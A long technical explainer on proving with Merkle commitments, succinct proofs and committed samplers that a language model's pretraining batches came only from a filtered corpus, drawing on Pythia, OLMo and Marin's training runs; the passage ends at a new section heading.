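# Proving that training batches came only from a committed, filtered corpus

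## The claim to be proved and the cryptography behind it

Pretraining is the long first phase of making a language model. Software runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts its numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Some developers first filter the text to remove documents that would teach, for example, how to make biological weapons. They reason that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers sometimes cite filtering to justify releasing the weights.

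A typical filter works in stages. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out biological-weapons knowledge, 91.58% of pretraining documents contained at most two blocklist terms and passed without further checks. A classifier, a program that scores text for hazard, could then check the rest and remove documents that scored above a threshold. The documents that the filter keeps make up the retained corpus. Those it removes are called excluded documents, and the model should never train on them.

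Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word that it filtered its training data. Anthropic has described using a classifier to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI has described doing something similar for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI said of the large companies, "who knows if they do it" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

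Examining a finished model does not show whether it was trained only on the committed corpus. A membership inference attack is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests cannot serve as proof. To trust one, an outsider must know how often it gives a false alarm. Measuring that would require comparable models trained without the text, and retraining a large model to get them is expensive. Their argument concerns data owners who want to prove that a model did use their work. Proving that it did not is no easier, since a model may have been trained on a document without memorising it in any detectable way. The evidence therefore has to come from the training process.

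### The claim and the links around it

Two parties take part. The trainer trains the model and makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. Before training starts, the trainer publishes a commitment to the retained corpus, which is a short value that fixes the corpus without revealing it. During training, a piece of software called the data loader selects and orders training examples, token sequences of fixed length, and groups them into batches. Write D for the retained corpus, T for the number of training steps and B_t for the batch recorded at step t. The claim is then:

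**for every step t from 0 to T − 1, and for every training example x in B_t, x ∈ D.**

A proof of this claim is a loader proof. The claim still holds if the trainer repeats, skips or reorders documents, because none of these lets an excluded document in. A training example often packs together pieces of several documents, so either "x ∈ D" has to mean that every piece of x comes from a document in D, or the trainer has to commit to the packed examples themselves.

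The words "for every" set a high standard. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a broader task, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which a trainer must convince a verifier that weights W* resulted from training on a dataset D*. An honest trainer should pass with high probability, and any trainer who reports a different dataset should fail with high probability. Choi et al. acknowledge that a verifier who uses much less compute than the training run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few data points. A trainer who used a handful of excluded documents and reported only the filtered corpus would create such a difference.

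What the model learns depends on the weight updates, and each update is a gradient step:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t, B_t)

Here θ_t is the weights at step t, L is the loss (a measure of the model's error on the batch), ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts y as w·x and has loss (w·x − y)². If w starts at 1 and the model trains on the example x = 2, y = 6, the gradient is 2x(w·x − y) = −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8. The example x = 1, y = 9 gives the same gradient and so the same new weight. Someone who sees only the weights before and after the step cannot tell which example the trainer used. Such coincidences are far harder to arrange in real models, which have billions of weights, but *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*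 (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which a model's parameters come out the same with or without a given data point.

Getting from the loader claim to "excluded documents never reached training" takes five links.

| Link | What has to be true | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Every document in D passed the declared filter | A check of the filter's verdicts on committed documents |
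| **Loading** | **Every training example in every recorded batch comes from D** | **A loader proof** |
| Updating | Each weight update is the gradient step on the recorded batch | A gradient proof, or replay (recomputing recorded steps) |
| No other updates | Training began from the declared initial weights, and only recorded steps changed them | An unbroken chain of commitments from first weights to last, with every step checked |
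| Release | The published weights are the final θ_T | A comparison of the published weights with the last commitment |

A loader proof covers only the loading link. In the claim, B_t is the batch that the trainer recorded. The updating link covers whether the processors computed on that batch.

Other proposals aim to cover more. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves in one statement that batches B_t ⊆ D exist and that the optimiser's equations hold at every step from a hash of the initial weights to a hash of the final ones. The proof covers everything from loading to release, but only for fine-tuning (a shorter, later phase of training) of small add-on matrices, not for pretraining. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to give a verifier confidence that a model was trained on a declared input stream "with no undeclared updates", using random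 replay to check recorded steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the chips so that a developer can show that no forbidden run happened, partly by proving which runs took place.

The filtering step gets the least attention. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a verifiable pipeline as a series of processes in which each provably takes the previous one's output as its input. They found that existing pipelines were not fully verifiable at the stage that turns raw data into the final training set, and that nobody had yet built a complete verifiable pipeline. Later work often assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. The threat model in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for instance, makes this assumption and leaves out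 a provider who forges the dataset.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, a standard choice with 256-bit outputs, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A cryptographic hash function must be collision resistant, which means it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are unlimited possible inputs and a limited number of outputs.

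Hashes can be used to build commitments, which must be binding and hiding. A commitment is binding if the trainer cannot later open it to different data, and hiding if the verifier can learn nothing about the data from it. Collision resistance makes a hash binding. A bare hash does not hide well, because a verifier who suspects that the trainer committed to a particular web page can hash that page and compare. The usual remedy is to hash the document together with a long random string that the trainer keeps secret. Binding helps only if the trainer publishes the commitment before training, since otherwise the trainer could choose the corpus to fit the record.

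A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to a whole list. Suppose the retained corpus has four documents, d1 to d4. The trainer hashes each one to get h1 to h4, then hashes the results in pairs, h12 = H(h1 | h2) and h34 = H(h3 | h4), where the bar means joining end to end, and computes the root R = H(h12 | h34). The trainer publishes only R. To show that d3 is in the corpus, the trainer gives the verifier a membership proof, which consists of d3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes d3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with that, and checks that the result equals R. Passing off an excluded document as d3 would require a hash collision. The number of hashes to check grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

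In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed recording the initial weights, the training procedure and the order of the data in a signed hash tree, so that a verifier could rerun all or part of the training. He warned that such a record does not show that the data are clean. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *SciCheck*, where the trainer publishes one Merkle root per pass through the data and the verifier reruns random segments. Their models had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

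### Succinct proofs, soundness and zero knowledge

For a large corpus, handing over Merkle paths one by one forces the verifier to check every path and the trainer to reveal its documents or at least their hashes. Succinct proofs spare the verifier from checking each path, and zero knowledge lets the trainer keep the documents and hashes private.

A proof system starts from a public statement and a witness, the private information that makes the statement true. In a loader proof, the statement contains R and a commitment to the recorded batches, and the witness contains the documents and their paths. The trainer expresses the check as constraints, elementary equations that the witness must satisfy. For example, to prove knowledge of a number w with w² + w = 12, a prover needs only two constraints, u = w·w and u + w = 12. The proof is succinct if it is short and the verifier can check it much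 faster than redoing the computation. Such a proof is commonly called a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

The prover's work grows with the number of constraints, which is a reason to prove only the data loading. That proof needs none of the arithmetic in gradient steps, which consists mostly of multiply-and-add operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that each multiply-and-add takes about 90 constraints in the number formats that training hardware uses. It cites an earlier estimate that proving training with existing methods would add an overhead of about 500,000 times, though its own design aims for a far lower overhead.

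Completeness means that an honest trainer can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that no trainer with feasible computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Soundness alone is too weak for proving membership. Because a hash maps many inputs to far fewer outputs, some set of sibling values leading up to R almost certainly exists for any text, including an excluded document. Nobody can find those values, but the statement "a path from this document to R exists" is still true, so proving it would not violate soundness. Balan and colleagues give a simpler example: SHA-256 must have collisions among 257-bit inputs, so proving that one exists does not show that the prover has found it.

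Proving membership requires knowledge soundness, which means that an efficient procedure, the extractor, could recover a valid witness from any prover who produces an accepted proof. A trainer who passes must therefore hold a path to R, and collision resistance ensures that the document at the leaf of that path is one the trainer committed to. For proofs of training as a whole, *ZKBoost* (2026) similarly requires the prover to know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm derives from it.

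Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. The verifier would learn that every training example in a batch is under R, but not which documents the examples came from. A succinct proof is not necessarily zero knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that blockchain developers often put "zk" in the names of systems that rely only on short proofs of public data. A trainer with proprietary text therefore has to check for zero knowledge separately.

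### Membership in D and the absence of a named document

Even if the trainer proves with perfect soundness that every batch came from D, the verifier still does not know what D contains. R is a 256-bit string, and the root of an unfiltered collection looks as random as the root of a filtered one. A trainer who filtered nothing could commit to the whole unfiltered collection and truthfully prove that every batch came from it.

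To conclude that no recorded batch contained an excluded document e, the verifier needs both e ∉ D and B_t ⊆ D for every t. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat the two as separate proofs. In their setting, a person asks a company to delete a record d, and the company must give both a proof of training and a proof of non-membership, d ∉ D′, where D′ is the updated dataset. The guarantee must also cover every later update, or the company could put the record back. Liu and Sharma likewise provide separate queries for whether a sample was in the training data and whether it was absent.

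Absence proofs cover only exact records, which limits their use for web text. In the scheme of Eisenhofer and colleagues, each record has a unique identifier, so a dishonest company could restore the same data under a new identifier. They leave that problem open, partly because a second user might honestly hold identical data. Web text has the same problem even when no one is dishonest, because a reposted copy of e with one changed character has a different hash, and a proof that e is absent does not show that the copy is absent.

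A developer who filters for biological hazards is making a claim about a kind of document, which no list of names can cover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose opening randomly sampled entries of the committed dataset, running a public classifier on them inside the proof, and bounding the share of the corpus that the classifier would flag. If the verifier samples 10,000 documents from a billion and the classifier flags none, an exact calculation puts the flagged share below about 0.046% with 99% confidence (the Hoeffding bound they use is looser). D could still contain up to about 460,000 flagged documents, and a trainer could load every one of them under a valid loader proof.

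## How documents become batches: Pythia and OLMo

Most developers keep their data loaders private, but two families of open models come with enough files to reconstruct theirs. EleutherAI released the first, Pythia, in 2023 for studying how models learn. *Pythia* presents 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with tools for rebuilding their exact data loaders. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the second, OLMo. Its newest members, the five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and follow Pythia's approach. Ai2 released their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

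### From text to training examples

Before training, a tokeniser cuts each document into tokens and replaces each token with a number. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to Ai2's training library, tells trainers to do this in advance and save the numbers in long arrays, with an end-of-text token after each document. The loader therefore never handles text. If the trainer commits to hashes of the text, the proof must also specify the tokeniser and show that it turns the committed text into the numbers in the batches.

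The loader then has to fit documents of every length into training examples of one length. The simplest method in the guide joins all documents end to end and cuts the result at regular intervals. Suppose an example holds 8 tokens and there are four documents, d1 to d4, of 5, 11, 5 and 3 tokens. With their end-of-text tokens they fill 28 places:

| Training example | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | All of d1 and its end token, then tokens 1–2 of d2 |
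| 2 | Tokens 3–10 of d2 |
| 3 | Token 11 of d2 and its end token, then all of d3 and its end token |
| Left over | All of d4 and its end token |

OLMo's loader ignores any tokens left over at the end of a file, so d4 would never reach the model. Real examples are much longer. Pythia's have 2,049 tokens, so each of the first 2,048 has a next token to predict. Examples in the main training stage of Olmo 3, Ai2's larger 2025 model family, have 8,192 tokens.

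OLMo-core offers other methods too. One packs whole documents into examples and splits only documents longer than an example. Another puts each document in its own example and fills the remaining space with padding tokens. A third interleaves chunks of different documents to make the model connect tokens that are far apart. A verifier must know which method the trainer used to rebuild the examples.

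### Shuffling, mixing and repetition

OLMo's loader shuffles finished examples. GPT-NeoX, the library that EleutherAI used for Pythia, can shuffle twice, first the documents and then the examples cut from them. It stores the result in index files and leaves the text where it is, so changing the seed changes the order without reprocessing the text. *pile preshuffled seeds*, EleutherAI's data card for PolyPythias, a set of Pythia-scale models it trained with different random seeds, lists three index files for each of ten seeds. One gives the order of the documents and takes up 842 MB, enough for about 210 million document numbers of four bytes each. Another gives the document and position at which each example starts, and the last gives the order of the examples.

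EleutherAI also published Pythia's training data already shuffled. A batch has 1,024 examples, so example j of step k is item 1,024k + j. According to EleutherAI, each model processed 299,892,736,000 tokens, or exactly 143,000 steps. That is just under one epoch (one full pass) over the Pile, EleutherAI's public text collection, and about one and a half epochs for the models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

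Larger runs also mix sources in chosen proportions. The course notes *OLMo 3 Pretraining* reproduce Ai2's figures for Olmo 3, which show a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and a final mix of 5.93 trillion. Web pages fell from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Code rose from 137 billion to 409 billion, so the average code document was included about three times, and one set of mathematical web pages was included more than four times. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* shows that the loader can shuffle all sources together, interleave them, or present them in sequence as a curriculum. None of these choices affects whether the membership claim holds.

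### Documents or packed examples: what to commit to

Suppose the trainer has published a hash of every document in D. None of those hashes matches any of the three examples in the table. Example 1 joins two documents, and example 2 is the middle of one. The hash of d2 helps check tokens 3 to 10 only if the verifier, or the proof, also has the rest of d2.

The proof has to rule out examples spliced together from arbitrary fragments of documents in D. If it showed only that every piece of an example comes from some document in D, a trainer could assemble almost any excluded document from single words cut out of harmless ones. For the simplest packing method, the proof would show that each example is one unbroken stretch of a stream of whole documents, separated only by end-of-text tokens.

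One remedy is to commit to the packed examples, so that each training example is a leaf of the Merkle tree and checking membership is straightforward. Pythia's run used about 146 million examples, so a membership proof for one of them needs 28 sibling hashes. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens make about 724 million examples, so a proof needs 30. The trainer must still show that it packed these examples from documents that had passed the filter. A verifier could open a random sample of examples and run the classifier on them, but the classifier would be scoring fragments, and it might pass the middle of a document that it would have flagged as a whole. The trainer also needs a new commitment whenever the example length changes, as it does in Olmo 3's last stage, which extends the models' context to 64,000 tokens.

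The other remedy is to commit to documents and prove the packing. The leaves are then the same documents that were filtered, and one root can be used for every example length and mixture. However, the proof takes more work, because for each example it must identify the pieces, show that each comes from a committed document after tokenisation, and show that together they fill the example without splicing. If each hash covers a whole document, a naive proof would also rehash that document for every example it appears in, and a book of 100,000 tokens runs through at least 13 of Olmo 3's examples. Hashing the book in small blocks would avoid most of that rehashing.

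A trainer could also commit to both the documents and the packed examples, and prove once, before training, that the examples came from the documents. The proof for each step would then need only the check that takes little computation. This suits OLMo's simplest method, where only the order of the examples changes between epochs. It suits GPT-NeoX less well, because shuffling documents before cutting them can produce different examples in a second epoch.

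### How a seed fixes the order

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* numbers the examples from 0 to N − 1 and shuffles the list with a generator whose seed is s + e, where s is the trainer's seed and e is the epoch. If π is the shuffled list and each batch has b examples, then within an epoch:

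B_t = {x_π(tb), x_π(tb+1), …, x_π(tb+b−1)}

If seven examples are shuffled into the order 4, 0, 6, 3, 5, 1, 2 and the batch size is two, the batches are {4, 0}, {6, 3} and {5, 1}. Example 2 is left over, so the loader drops it for that epoch. For Olmo 3, the full shuffled list would take about 2.9 GB, but anyone with the seed and the code can regenerate it.

If the trainer publishes the seed, the batch size and a commitment to the numbered examples before training, the verifier knows in advance which example belongs in each position of every batch. A recorded batch with a different example in any position is wrong, even if that example is in D. This check is stricter than the membership claim requires, and it leaves the trainer less room to adjust the record afterwards. A trainer who can try many seeds can still pick a favourable one, which is a problem that cryptographic samplers are meant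 to solve.

The batches depend on more than the seed. MaxText, Google's training library, has a loader for OLMo's data that computes a hash over the example length, the tokeniser's name and the list of files with their token counts. According to a comment in the code, changing any of these would silently produce different batches after a restart. The batches also depend on the version of the code. OLMo-core puts a version number in the name of its order file, which programmers are meant to raise when the logic changes. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a major upgrade to the library in October.

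### What breaks a fixed order in practice

Marin, an open project, published a candid retrospective on how the training run for its 32-billion-parameter model departed from its plan. The final model processed about 6.4 trillion tokens.

At step 18,500, Marin lost some of its machines and cut the batch size from 8,192 examples to 7,680. It changed back about 2,500 steps later. Each change moves the boundaries of all later batches. OLMo-core allows the batch size to change mid-run only by a whole-number factor. After a restart with a new batch size, it divides the number of tokens processed so far by the new size and rounds down, so a few examples can be repeated.

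Marin also switched on a rule that skipped any weight update that was unusually large compared with recent ones, so the model learned nothing from those batches even though the loader had delivered them. These skips can't be predicted from a seed, because they depend on the weights. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* has a milder rule that ignores the loss on examples in which a short pattern repeats 32 times or more. Neither practice lets an excluded document in, but both mean that a list of loaded batches can include data that did not contribute to the weight updates.

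Restarts are harder to account for. Around step 80,000, Marin's training became unstable. The team tried two repairs, discarded both, changed the architecture and continued from the weights saved at step 80,000. It later discarded a final phase of 32,000 steps and reran it with different data. The history of such a run is a tree with discarded branches. A loader proof for the surviving branch is enough only if that branch reused no weights from a discarded one.

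Marin also changed its mixture, switching to a new one at step 160,000 and adding a collection of Python code at about step 174,000. The team replaced its shuffling method too, after a jump in the training loss suggested that neighbouring batches held similar data. A trainer can hardly commit at the start to data that it has not yet chosen, so each addition needs its own evidence of filtering and its own commitment before the first batch that uses it.

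Planned stages raise the same issue. All Olmicro models go through pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected data, then 100 billion tokens of long documents. The later stages make up under 4% of the largest model's tokens but 32% of the smallest's, and a proof that covered only pretraining would miss them. The proof must also link the end of each stage to the start of the next. According to Park's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, each Olmicro stage takes only the weights from the previous one. Olmo 3 also carried over the optimiser's state (running averages of past gradients), so its link would have to cover both the weights and that state.

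### What outsiders can check

With Pythia's files, anyone can list the text in the batch for any step, search the whole training order for a given document and compare the checkpoints before and after it appears. Ai2's *Olmo 3* similarly advertises "full traceability back to training data" for the Olmo 3 models. These checks apply to the published files, and neither they nor the libraries' own safeguards show that the run used those files. The dataset fingerprint in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.numpy_dataset* is a SHA-256 hash, but it covers the settings and the names and sizes of the files, not their contents. Replacing a document with an excluded one of the same token count would leave the fingerprint unchanged. It is meant to catch accidents, but a commitment that guards against a dishonest trainer has to hash the tokens themselves.

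A loader proof might have caught an accident in Marin's training. One of Marin's mathematics collections included questions from GSM8K, a standard test of arithmetic reasoning. The team changed its preprocessing to drop the file, but its cluster had stored an earlier copy, so the test questions were still used in the abandoned final phase of training. If Marin had committed to the cleaned collection, it could not have produced a valid proof for the batches with those questions, but it could have done so if it had built the commitment from the stored copy.

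Rerunning the training gives some evidence about which data went in, but not at the level of single documents. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, rebuilt the loader and matched Ai2's loss curve through the full 5.93 trillion tokens. The team did this with the publicly released mix, which they list among their simplifications of the original recipe, so a matching curve cannot show exactly which files Ai2 used. The training loss also failed to expose a loader bug, later caught by tests on held-out text, that made their model seem better than the original because it had memorised data.

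One of the Pythia models may not have followed its published data order. Researchers suspected that the 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" model had been trained on the wrong data, so *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* restarted training from the model's first checkpoint with each version of the Pile. No rerun matched the published weights exactly, partly because rounding varies with the number of processors. In the closest pair of reruns, the weights ended at a distance of 2.36 from the published ones with the standard Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. A 70-million-parameter model whose training data was not in doubt ended closer with the deduplicated data. The author calls the result "convincing but not conclusive", and the test compared two entire datasets, which differ far more than a corpus with and without a handful of excluded documents.

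## Merkle proofs of membership and absence, with a committed sampler

The most direct loader proof is one Merkle path for each training example in the record. If the trainer also commits to a sampler, a rule that picks the examples for each step, the verifier can check the examples' order as well as their membership.

### A path through eight leaves

Suppose the trainer commits to eight training examples, x0 to x7. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy hash with outputs from 0 to 100. It combines a left value a and a right value b into the remainder of 2a + 3b after division by 101. If the eight leaf hashes are 12, 7, 45, 88, 23, 64, 5 and 91, the next level is 45, 51, 36 and 81, the one above it is 41 and 12, and the root is 17.

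To prove that x5 belongs to the corpus, the trainer sends x5 and three sibling values, 23, 81 and 41. The verifier hashes x5, gets 64 and works up the tree. In binary, 5 is 101, and the verifier reads these digits from right to left. A 1 means that the current value goes to the right of its sibling, and a 0 means that it goes to the left.

| Level | Digit | Sibling | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
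| 1 | 1 | 23 | 2·23 + 3·64 = 238 | 36 |
| 2 | 0 | 81 | 2·36 + 3·81 = 315 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 41 | 2·41 + 3·12 = 118 | 17 |

The last value equals the root, so the verifier accepts. If the trainer had sent a different example, with the hash 65, the same siblings would have led to 35. The toy hash is easy to defeat, because a trainer who replaced the sibling 23 with 72 could make 65 lead to the root, 17. With a sound cryptographic hash, nobody knows how to find such a replacement sibling.

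The digits tie the path to a position. A verifier who expects example 5 uses the digits 1, 0, 1, so they will reject a valid path for example 6, whose digits from the right are 0, 1, 1.

The verifier must also require exactly three levels. Otherwise the trainer could commit to a 64-byte leaf made of the hashes of two excluded documents, joined end to end. A filter for hazardous text would have no reason to remove this leaf, because it looks like gibberish. The trainer could then convince the verifier that either document was in the corpus by extending the path one level below the leaf. The usual defence is to fix the depth, or to hash leaves and inner nodes with different prefixes.

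Designs differ in what each leaf contains. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying training, each leaf is a hash of the item together with its position. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with tampering in audio datasets, hashes an identifier, a label and the hashes of the files, so changing a single label changes the root. The trainer checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. This check protects an honest trainer from altered files, but not an outsider from a dishonest trainer. Akgül and colleagues, in their Verifiable Fine-Tuning design, add each example's source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing code. Because the trainer writes all of these entries, a leaf that identifies the filter's code records only the trainer's claim that the filter ran, and the verifier needs other evidence that it did.

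### Public and private sampling

Akgül and colleagues describe two ways to pick batches. In public sampling, the trainer and the verifier share a seed s. At step t, both feed s and t into a cryptographic random number generator to get the positions for that batch, and the trainer reveals the Merkle path for each position. If the generator gives positions 5 and 2 in the tree above, the verifier expects paths with the digits 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0 and rejects anything else.

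The trainer should not be able to choose the sampler's seed to suit itself. Akgül and colleagues have a notary record the commitments to the corpus, the initial weights and the training rules before training starts. *OVIG* also fixes the task in advance, so that both sides can reconstruct the batch schedule, and its verifying committee adds no randomness. If the trainer picks the seed, neither arrangement stops it from trying thousands in private and publishing the one that gives the most convenient batch order. A simple remedy is to make the seed a hash of the Merkle root and a public random number that nobody knows until after the trainer has published the root.

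With public sampling, sending a separate Merkle path for each example is inefficient over a whole pretraining run. In a corpus of 1.83 billion training examples, each path has 31 hashes, and at 32 bytes per hash the paths total 1.8 terabytes. The trainer could instead send the full list of leaf hashes, about 59 gigabytes, and let the verifier rebuild the tree. If each leaf also contains a secret random string, the list reveals nothing about the text.

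With such a list, a record that consists only of positions proves little, because every number from 0 to N − 1 points to some leaf and the membership claim holds automatically. The Merkle paths become useful when the verifier sees an example's text, or when another proof uses the text as input.

Private sampling hides the positions. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that it knows a set of positions and paths that lead to the root. The calculation is the one in the table, but the leaf hash, the siblings and the digits all belong to the witness. A proof cannot take a different branch depending on a secret digit, so it swaps the two values by arithmetic. Write v for the current value, u for its sibling and d for the digit:

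d·(d − 1) = 0

left = v + d·(u − v)

right = u − d·(u − v)

The first equation forces d to be 0 or 1. When d is 0, v goes on the left and u on the right, and when d is 1 they swap. The equations are the same in both cases, so the verifier learns nothing about the position.

Membership proofs show that the examples came from the corpus, but not that a fair sampler chose them. In private mode, Akgül and colleagues seed the generator with a secret number that stays in the witness. Their protocol does not specify that the trainer must commit to this number before training, so a trainer could try many numbers and keep the one that gives the order they prefer. If the trainer committed to the number in advance and then combined it with a public random number drawn later, the order would be fixed but remain private.

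With private sampling, outsiders cannot replay a step because they do not know its batch. Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing private and public sampling, for example by making every tenth epoch public. Pretraining often has only one epoch, so the public windows would have to be ranges of steps. A trainer who knew those ranges beforehand could train honestly in them and use different data elsewhere. Verifiable Fine-Tuning defends against this by proving every update and linking each one to a commitment to its batch in a chain of hashes. If the trainer offers only a loader proof, which lacks this defence, the verifier should choose the public ranges after the trainer has committed to the whole record.

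### Quotas by source

A trainer may also want to prove how much of each kind of data it used. One of the policies that Akgül and colleagues simulate limits medical examples to 5% of an epoch. They write such quotas as an inequality. Let e_t be a list with a 1 for every example in batch t and a 0 for every other example in the corpus. Let M be a table of zeros and ones that assigns each example to a source, and let γ be the list of limits. Over an epoch, the trainer has to prove, for every source:

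Σ_t M·e_t ≤ γ

Suppose that examples 0 to 3 are web pages, 4 and 5 are code, and 6 and 7 are medical papers, with limits of 4, 2 and 1 respectively. The batches {5, 2}, {0, 6} and {3, 7} use three web pages, one piece of code and two medical papers, so they exceed the limit of one medical paper.

Proof systems work with remainders, so −1 becomes a very large positive number. The trainer therefore has to prove that each limit minus its count lies in a small range, such as 0 to 2³². For the medical papers, the difference is −1, which falls outside the range, so the trainer cannot complete the proof.

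In pretraining, e_t would have 1.83 billion entries at every step. A practical version would probably read the source from each leaf while checking its path, and add one to a running count.

A quota of zero keeps out a category of documents only if the labels are right, and the trainer wrote the labels. A hazardous paper labelled "web page" would count towards the web quota.

### What the paths cost for 15 trillion tokens

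Akgül and colleagues report proving times for their system, but nothing available supports them. The paper promises code, scripts and software containers but links to none of them. It does not name the base model or the particular proof system, and it refers to a missing appendix. Parts of the set-up also conflict. The main dataset has 200,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 3,100 steps per epoch, yet the paper gives results for epochs of 10,000 steps. The default is a single training epoch, yet the paper describes making every tenth epoch public. The design is still useful, but estimates of proving time need another source.

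Suppose a trainer splits a corpus of 15 trillion tokens into training examples of 8,192 tokens and uses each example once. The tree has about 1.83 billion leaves and needs 31 levels. The trainer uses Poseidon, a hash designed for use inside proofs. Suppose also that each hash call takes in eight tokens and needs 75 constraints, and that the trainer proves a billion constraints a second on 1,024 GPUs. The constraint count and proving speed are assumptions that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make for their own design.

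| | Checking the paths | Hashing the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hash calls per example | 31 | 1,024 |
| Constraints per example | about 2,300 | about 77,000 |
| Constraints for the corpus | about 4.3 × 10¹² | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Proving time | about 71 minutes | about 39 hours |

The second column is in addition to the first. Even so, 39 hours of hashing on 1,024 GPUs is about 40,000 GPU-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model at roughly ten million GPU-hours, so the hashing would add about 0.4%.

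These numbers are rough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also give a figure of about 1,500 constraints for a path of 30 levels, or 50 per hash. At that rate the paths would take about 47 minutes. The choice of hash affects the time far more. SHA-256 needs about 7,500 constraints per call by their estimate, which would raise the time for the paths to almost five days. Hashing the tokens with it, at 16 tokens per call, would take about 81 days. A trainer who has already committed to its corpus with SHA-256 would do well to build a second tree with a hash that needs fewer constraints, and prove once that both trees contain the same data.

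Whether the trainer has to hash the tokens inside the proof depends on what else it wants to prove. A Merkle path starts from a leaf hash and doesn't use the text itself. If the record of a batch is a list of leaf hashes, the paths are enough, because each leaf hash already commits to its tokens. The trainer has to hash the tokens inside the proof when the text must stay private and another part of the proof depends on it. For example, the trainer may have used a different hash or layout to commit to the batches that the processors received. To show that this commitment and the corpus commitment cover the same text, the proof has to open both. A gradient proof, or a proof that runs a classifier on the text, needs the same link because it takes the tokens as input.

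The trainer can avoid most of this computation if it is allowed to show some examples to the verifier, as in a random replay. The verifier then hashes them on an ordinary processor, outside any proof. If the text has to stay private but the verifier checks only a random 1% of steps, hashing their tokens inside the proof takes about 23 minutes instead of 39 hours.

Proving every path separately also repeats a lot of work, since all 1.83 billion paths share the same few hashes near the root. A tree has about as many inner nodes as leaves, so the trainer could recompute the whole tree once inside a proof with about 1.4 × 10¹¹ constraints, which would take a little over two minutes at the same speed. The trainer would still have to match the batches, in their shuffled order, against the leaves, and could use lookup arguments to do so.

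### Proving absence with neighbouring leaves

To prove that an excluded document is absent from the corpus, the trainer can sort the leaves by their hashes. The toy leaves, in order, are 5, 7, 12, 23, 45, 64, 88 and 91. Suppose an excluded document has the hash 50. The trainer gives the paths for 45 and 64. The digits of those paths show that the two leaves are at positions 4 and 5, so no leaf can lie between them and 50 is not in the list. A dummy leaf at each end handles hashes below 5 or above 91.

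The argument fails if the list is out of order. A dishonest trainer could replace the 91 at the end with 50 and leave 45 and 64 where they are. It could then give a convincing proof that the document is absent, even though it is in the tree. The trainer therefore has to prove, once, that every leaf is larger than the one before. It can do this while recomputing the tree inside a proof, which adds one comparison per leaf.

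After that, proving absence takes little computation. Each excluded document needs two comparisons and two paths, which together take about 4,650 constraints in a tree of 31 levels, not counting the comparisons. At a billion constraints a second, the paths for a list of 100 million excluded documents would take about eight minutes.

The leaves of this tree must be whole documents, because packed training examples do not carry document hashes. If a trainer keeps a second tree for packed examples, the two must be linked. Otherwise the trainer could prove that a document is absent from one tree and load it from the other.

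Unless the trainer makes these proofs zero-knowledge, each one also reveals two hashes from the corpus. A verifier who asks about enough documents can collect most of the hashes and use them to check whether a guessed document is in the corpus.

### Zero-knowledge sets and the bank's records

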